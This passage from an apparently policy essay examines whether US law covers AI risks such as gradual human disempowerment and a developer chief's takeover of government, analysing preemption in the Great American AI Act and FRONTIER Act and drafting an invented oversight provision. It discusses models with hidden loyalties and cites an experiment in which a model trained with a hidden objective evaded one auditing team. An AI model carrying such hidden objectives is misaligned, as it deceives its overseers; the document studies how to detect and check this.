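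But disempowerment depends on the bottom row, and neither higher profits nor a higher tax on them improves it. The better a government replaces its lost wage taxes, the less it needs workers. Consumption taxes would still come partly from ordinary people, but if many of them lived on benefits, the government would be taxing money it had given them.

If anything, governments have so far come to depend more on revenue from wages. Taxes on labor drove OECD revenues to a record in 2024. In the EU, social contributions alone reached 14.3% of GDP in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in N1's *Hrvatska u samom vrhu EU-a po rastu poreznih prihoda*. A sustained reversal would be an early warning of gradual disempowerment, although aging populations and tax reforms also affect these figures.

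### Running the coverage test on everything at once

Suppose the companies in one country hand most office work to AI over 20 years, mainly by not replacing people who leave. Ministries use AI to draft regulations and decide claims. Most people get their news and advice from AI systems. Elections take place on time and nobody conspires, but by the end ministers can't explain most of the rules they sign, and a newly elected government can change very little without breaking services that nobody knows how to run by hand.

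| Body of law | What it deals with | Why it misses this case |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Collusion, harmful mergers, shutting out rivals | Each company automates by itself |
| Constitutional law | Violations of rights, acts without legal authority | Officials may buy software and follow its advice |
| Employment law | Dismissals | Most of the jobs disappear as people leave |
| Tax and welfare law | Revenue and lost income | Everyone pays what they owe, and benefits replace money but not influence |
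| Treaties | Repression, attacks on democratic institutions | Elections continue and no institution closes |

To cover gradual disempowerment, a law must first regulate the harmful conduct, but no single act is harmful. For example, a ministry that uses AI to decide claims in a minute instead of a month has improved its service. A legislator could forbid this, but would have to justify the longer wait to claimants.

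The law also does poorly on the second question, whether it binds the actor whose choice matters. If one ministry kept its human staff, the others would still replace theirs, and if one company kept its staff, competitors with lower costs might drive it out of business. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the response has to come downstream of the developer, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. The state is the only actor that could bind everyone, but it is also one of the systems that are drifting.

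Once the first two answers are "no", the others hardly matter. An agency can't investigate a breach that doesn't exist, and a voter who feels that elections have become pointless would lack standing in a US federal court. Existing law covers parts of gradual disempowerment, such as an unlawful decision on somebody's benefits, but not the loss of influence as a whole.

### Whether the enforcers weaken too

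A defender of existing law can answer that legislators will fill the gap when the harm becomes visible. Critics reply that by then the people who would have to write and enforce the new rules will have lost influence too. This could happen in several ways:

- **Money.** An agency's budget would come increasingly from taxes on the companies it regulates.
- **Knowledge.** Inspectors who rely on AI to read a company's records can't easily tell when the AI is wrong. If employers hire fewer beginners, as some already seem to, there will later be fewer experts to ask.
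- **Leverage.** In August 1980 strikes at the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere made Poland's communist government accept an independent trade union. A government whose shipyards ran themselves could have waited.
- **Opinion.** Voters who get their picture of the world from AI systems may never demand enforcement.

If the critics are right, one institution can't be relied on to catch what another misses, as people usually assume. Suppose that four institutions could each stop a harmful policy and that each has a 30% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is less than 1% (0.3⁴) if they fail independently, but 30% if a common cause makes them fail together.

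The critics explain well how this could happen, but they don't yet have much evidence that it is happening. Judges still rule against governments and the largest technology companies. AI could also strengthen enforcers, since a small labor inspectorate could check every payroll record in the country instead of a sample. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether agencies can still do their work when a supplier withdraws or gives bad advice, and an auditor could test that now.

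The claim changes what a defender has to prove. Showing that a court or regulator is independent today isn't enough if the harm takes 20 years to arrive. The claim also implies that early rules are more valuable than late ones, because today's enforcers still have the staff and public support to apply them.

### Votes and property

One reply is that people would keep the vote, and voters could tax the machines and share out the money. Pensioners are the best evidence that people can lose economic importance without losing political influence. They do little paid work, and most wouldn't fight in a war, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote in large numbers.

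Still, pensioners live in countries that need everyone else's work, and younger voters expect to be old one day. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if almost all of them were in the pensioners' position. Elections also need officials who carry out the result and candidates who understand what they are promising to change. Kulveit and colleagues think AI can weaken voting in such ways without anybody abolishing it.

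Property is a weaker protection. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people have little capital to fall back on. Wider share ownership would help with that, but owners would still need the state to enforce their rights.

### States that live on oil and diamonds

As a warning, Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which fund themselves with income from natural resources instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved its elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

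However, Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth. Botswana depends heavily on diamonds, yet its voters peacefully removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship.

However, Norway is a poor model for a country that doesn't need its workers, because its government still depended heavily on people with jobs in 2023. Personal income tax and social security contributions supplied 45% of its tax revenue that year, while taxes on company income supplied 28.8%, against an OECD average of 11.9%. Norway was also a democracy with strong courts before it found oil.

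These cases are evidence against the idea that a government must stop serving its people once it no longer needs their taxes. They also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which institutions exist beforehand. But even Kuwait needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and an AI-run state might not, so no oil state has fully tested the argument.

### Slow change and public resistance

Slow change leaves time to legislate, and the EU took only about four years to agree on its general data protection law. But legislators often use that time badly when the burdens of acting come before the benefits. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992. Delay also makes some measures harder. A ministry can easily keep 50 experienced caseworkers, but training replacements may take years if it dismisses them.

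Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a better version of the reply. He thinks gradual scenarios treat technology as the cause of change and people as passive. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but in his view they leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People's beliefs about AI matter as well as what AI does, much as a rumor of insolvency can bring down a sound bank. He therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, and doubts that a whole society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

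That is a strong objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment is likely. It is a weaker argument for leaving the risk to existing law, because opposition usually succeeds by changing the law. Some kinds of opposition also work only while somebody needs the protesters. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI because studios couldn't yet make films without them.

### Whether the idea is too vague for law

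A statute can't simply forbid people to become less influential, because influence is hard to define and measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses permanent disempowerment as one way for civilization to fail, places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but notes that someone first has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, so a country ruled by 10 people might score well. People could also keep formal authority after losing real influence, and an inspector who checked only the formal rules would miss the loss.

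This objection succeeds against a general duty to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a court could not tell who had broken such a duty. But legislators rarely regulate a broad harm directly. They control air pollution, for example, by limiting specific substances from specific chimneys, and they can define parts of gradual disempowerment just as specifically.

**Automated public decisions** are the easiest part for law to cover. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a program known as Robodebt to estimate welfare recipients' incomes and demand repayments. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. EU data protection law gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them, though legislators can authorize exceptions. German administrative law allows fully automated decisions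 only where a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion. The United States has no comparable general rule.

The word "solely" is the weak point in the EU rule. In Poland, software used to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A rule meant to preserve human judgment therefore has to cover the official's time, access to the file and power to disagree, and require the agency to publish how often officials depart from the software's advice. A rate near zero doesn't prove that officials aren't using their judgment, since the software may be right, but auditors can use it to decide which decisions to examine.

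**Courts** are also specific enough for a law to cover. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk and therefore requires human oversight, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. A legislature could go further and require a named judge to decide every criminal case, hear the person concerned, and give reasons the judge can defend without the software.

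Elections offer the clearest legal principle. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without special technical knowledge. Legislators could apply the same test to other public decisions, such as how an agency allocates housing, though the judges were considering vote counting.

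Laws on who can hold office don't necessarily prevent AI from making the decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public tenders, but the formal decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Company law has a similar gap. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human beings but doesn't stop them from approving whatever an AI system recommends.

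Rules like these would keep people involved in particular decisions, and each could pass the coverage test because it names an act, an official and someone who can complain. They would not restore workers' bargaining power or make a government depend on its citizens. Culture would be harder to protect by law, because a law that decided how much of a country's news, music or friendship should come from people would raise freedom of expression problems and give the state a new power over what its citizens read and hear.

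## What to do with a risk that no law covers

When no existing law passes the coverage test for a risk, a legislator has four choices: widen the developer duty, amend the law that comes closest, create a body that looks for gaps, or wait until agreed signs of harm appear. A narrow safety law can rule out some of these choices if it stops states or other agencies from acting on risks it doesn't cover. A legislator should therefore first check the safety law for *preemption*, which is when a federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

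### What the Great American AI Act would have blocked

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It combined developer duties much like California's with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have exempted general laws, common-law claims and rules on AI use or deployment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

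Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no earlier statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects judges to look at what a state law does rather than its label. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain pork because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. The draft defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training and safety evaluation. Bullock therefore thinks the draft's ban would have voided much more than the frontier safety laws, including a Texas rule against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

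*The Great American AI Act* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen listed eight kinds of harm that the draft didn't address: employment discrimination, housing discrimination, consumer fraud, harm to young people's mental health, AI companions aimed at minors, deepfake exploitation, bias in lending and insurance, and growing market concentration. The first seven mostly come from how people use AI, so states could have continued to regulate much of that conduct.

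States would have had a harder time dealing with market concentration and the wider problem of concentrated power. Their general antitrust laws would have survived, but the ban would probably have blocked a state law requiring developers to record who uses their unreleased models, because such a law would regulate conduct before deployment.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties in the draft's transparency and audit sections would also have expired after three years.

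Bullock still calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules for auditors that Illinois, for example, doesn't have the capacity to write. But he thinks the draft as written would do more harm than good. States pass AI laws more easily than Congress does, so the ban could have frozen a 2026 framework in place while the risks grew. He would accept a one-for-one trade, with federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replacing state rules on the same subjects. He also wants protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. This would matter in a takeover, since much of the plan could be legal.

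### The bills that replaced it

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a narrower ban with no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The ban would protect every AI developer, although the bill's duties would apply only to companies that train frontier models.

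The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California does. That definition mostly leaves out takeovers, so a state could argue that its own audit rules for takeovers remain valid. But the bill also bars states from requiring reports of events that could lead to "catastrophic harm", a term it does not define. A developer would argue that a coup is a catastrophic harm and that the state's reporting rule is void.

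Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary's emergency orders are also the only way federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The antitrust agencies could still go to court for other reasons. The draft that Anthropic circulated, as the press described it, was less clear on this point.

Federal officials have also put pressure on states without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act when they conflict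 with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a state may back down before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending. In Utah, a frontier safety bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

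Dario Amodei opposes broad preemption. In his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, he writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's ban into such a floor, so that more protective state laws survive.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, prefers a single national standard. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that inconsistent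 rules cost small businesses the most.

A federal floor is easy to apply when a state shortens a reporting deadline from 15 days to three, but harder when a state covers a risk that the federal law omits, because a judge has no federal protection to compare with the state's rule.

### How to word a savings clause

A *savings clause* is a provision that preserves other laws. For a narrow safety law, it could read:

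> Nothing in this Act displaces any other federal law, or any state law or common-law claim, except a state requirement to publish a safety framework for a catastrophic risk as defined in section 2. The omission of a risk from this Act does not mean that Congress intends it to go unregulated. Compliance with this Act is not a defense to a claim under any other law.

The first sentence specifies the only power states lose, so judges don't have to guess where "development" ends. The second matters most for excluded risks, because a developer could otherwise argue that Congress considered a risk and chose to leave companies unregulated. The third preserves negligence suits.

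A vaguer clause may fail to preserve other claims. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices, even though the federal car safety statute preserved common-law claims. The clause should mention federal law too, because a regulatory statute can displace antitrust law without saying so. In 2007 the Court threw out an antitrust suit against a group of investment banks because it conflicted with securities regulation.

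### The four choices

| Choice | When it fits | Main cost | Usual failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the developer duty | The developer has the evidence or can stop the harm | Staff time and attention that would otherwise go to the listed risks | Companies file documents that satisfy the wording but contain little | Reports look alike, and no official acts on them |
| Amend the other law | An existing rule and enforcer come close | Long negotiations with people who have little interest in AI | Negotiators drop the part that would have closed the gap | The new version applies to the same events as the old one |
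| Create a body that watches for gaps | Many actors cause the harm, and no agency has the job of preventing it | A budget and a fight over jurisdiction | It gives advice that nobody has to answer | Recommendations go unanswered and seats stay empty |
| Wait with agreed triggers | The harm is slow, measurable and reversible | The harm that happens in the meantime | Legislators ignore the trigger or switch it off | The figure passes the threshold and nothing follows |

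Widening the developer safety duty is a suitable response to power concentration inside a developer. But Bullock writes that xAI complies with California's law through a safety framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. A wider duty therefore needs an authority that can set the minimum content of these frameworks.

Amending another law is a suitable way to address surveillance and much of labor displacement. For surveillance, Congress could require warrants for data that the government buys. On labor, California's SB 951 originally included a duty to report hiring stops, but it was removed during negotiations. The Great American AI Act never included one. It would have required employers to state AI's part in a mass layoff, but only in notices that the federal WARN Act already required.

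A monitoring body suits the risk of gradual disempowerment. The June draft included a small version of this, a public report on gaps in the federal government's powers to deal with job disruption. One report can't track a change that takes 20 years. A permanent body could, but such bodies are easy to weaken. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The Financial Stability Oversight Council still exists, but by October 2018 none of its designations remained.

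The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can't make rules, but the transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. One possible remedy is to give a similar body for AI the same right to a reply from any agency whose law it finds inadequate.

Waiting for a trigger suits income support for displaced workers, provided that the payments then start automatically. A trigger that only requires legislators to reconsider the issue is weak. Under a 2003 law, a warning about Medicare's finances requires the president to propose a fix, which Congress must then consider under a fast procedure. The first warning came in 2007. President Bush sent a proposal the following year, and the House voted to switch off the fast procedure. Waiting doesn't suit a takeover, because by the time the trigger is met, the person it was meant to stop may control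 the response.

### What a developer could do without proving society safe

Four duties would produce evidence about the excluded risks.

- **Logs of unreleased models.** The company records who uses them, with what permissions and for what declared purpose.
- **Checks for hidden loyalties.** Outside evaluators look for signs that a model secretly favors a person or company.
- **Reports on large government contracts.** The company states which functions its models perform and how long the agency would need to replace them.
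- **Labor data.** The company reports, by occupation, which tasks its customers hand over to AI. The June draft proposed only a voluntary scheme, which a company with embarrassing figures could ignore.

The checks for hidden loyalties are the least reliable. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. A law should therefore give evaluators that access, and nobody should treat a clean result as proof that a model has no hidden loyalties.

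The objection that extra checks would cost too much is the weakest. The FRONTIER Act would already require a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers, which spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. If the extra checks cost $5 million a year, that would be 1.5% of the smallest such developer's annual AI spending, and 0.15% for a developer that spends ten times as much.

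Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a log of what researchers ask an unreleased model would be valuable to competitors and spies. The log would also let managers monitor their staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reports that laboratories have already given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators could inspect the logs on the company's premises and copy only suspicious entries. Details of classified contracts would have to go to the congressional committees that already handle secrets, so the public would learn little about those contracts.

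Companies are allowed to lobby, and a ban on using AI for "improper political influence" would let a president investigate any developer that supported his opponents. The law should instead forbid secret access and hidden loyalties, which an evaluator can identify without judging anyone's politics. Requiring public reports also raises free speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech. A requirement to give factual records confidentially to an enforcer would be easier to defend.

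### A provision on power concentration

The following invented provision is aimed at the takeover scenario, in which a frontier developer's chief captures the government.

**Actor.** It binds any company that has trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and it binds the company's executives personally. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies that also have more than $50 million in revenue, so a company that sold almost nothing while it built its lead would escape them.

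The company has a duty to log every use of an unreleased model in a form that no single person can alter. Nobody, including the chief executive, may use the model without logging it or turn off its safeguards alone. Evaluators must check each model for hidden loyalties before it goes to a government or is used to train a successor. The company must also report every government contract worth more than $100 million a year.

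A panel of state attorneys general from both parties assigns the evaluators, and the company pays a fixed fee that it can't withhold. Bullock warns that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete to cause them the least trouble. The evaluators report to the panel and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The office can investigate but can't issue orders, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove.

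The evaluators must report within 72 hours if they find a gap in the log, a use that bypassed it, disabled safeguards or signs of a hidden loyalty. Employees who report any of these on reasonable grounds are legally protected, even if they turn out to be wrong.

**Remedy.** Any state attorney general on the panel can ask a federal judge for an immediate order that cuts off one person's access, preserves the log and puts the model under the control of directors who were not involved. The FRONTIER Act offers a precedent, since its emergency orders could restrict use by "particular persons". The order also binds the company's cloud supplier, which can shut the model down if the chief executive ignores the judge. If the FRONTIER Act becomes law, the provision must refer expressly to its section on emergency orders, or a developer could argue that the section forbids any other restriction.

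Evaluators can read a sample of the log instead of all of it. If a plot involves 40 sessions with the model and they read a random 5% of all sessions, the chance that they see at least one of the 40 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. They might still fail to recognize the plot, since a request for advice on persuading a senator could be ordinary lobbying.

| Question | Answer for the worked provision |
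|---|---|
| Conduct | Yes for secret use and hidden loyalties, no for open influence |
| Actor | Yes, but not a government agency that trains its own model |
| Authority | Good, if the log is complete and evaluators understand what they read |
| Case | State attorneys general, with evidence from evaluators and employees |
| Timing | Fair: evaluators could notice within weeks, before he controls anyone who could stop them |
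| Remedy | Good early, poor once the government depends on him, and weaker if the company owns its data centers |
| Independence | Good against the president, since he can't fire state officials, but they may share his politics |

The provision would cover the secret, early part of a takeover from inside a developer, which competition law and constitutional checks cover in name only. It would still leave out a chief executive who gains the same control openly. In the Apex story, the contract reports would have shown Congress how far the council relied on one supplier, but the evaluators might have missed the hidden bias, since weaker systems couldn't detect it.

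Developers would probably challenge the panel in court. They could argue, citing *Trump v. Slaughter*, that only officials who answer to the president may enforce a federal law in this way. If they won, states could enact much the same provision in state law, unless a federal statute preempted it.

### What the new Congress makes possible

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again. She may do so without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

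Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version of the bill would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the reported changes addresses power concentration. But auditors who examine self-improvement will have to look at how a company uses its unreleased models, so a duty to log that use would fit easily into the bill.

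The majorities aren't large enough to pass such a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for that. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. A provision has a better chance inside a bill the president wants to sign, such as the annual defense bill.

A House or Senate majority can investigate without the president's signature. Its committees can subpoena AI companies' government contracts and question executives about who has access to unreleased models. Democrats and outside groups have already named federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools as a subject for oversight. But a company or agency can resist a subpoena for months, and a party loses this power to the other when it loses its majority, so hearings are a poor substitute for a permanent duty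 to report.

Congress could also set up its own body to monitor AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI and then lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on it. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas.

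States may try the provision before Washington does, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Whether such a law lasts will depend on the wording of the preemption clause in the next federal bill.
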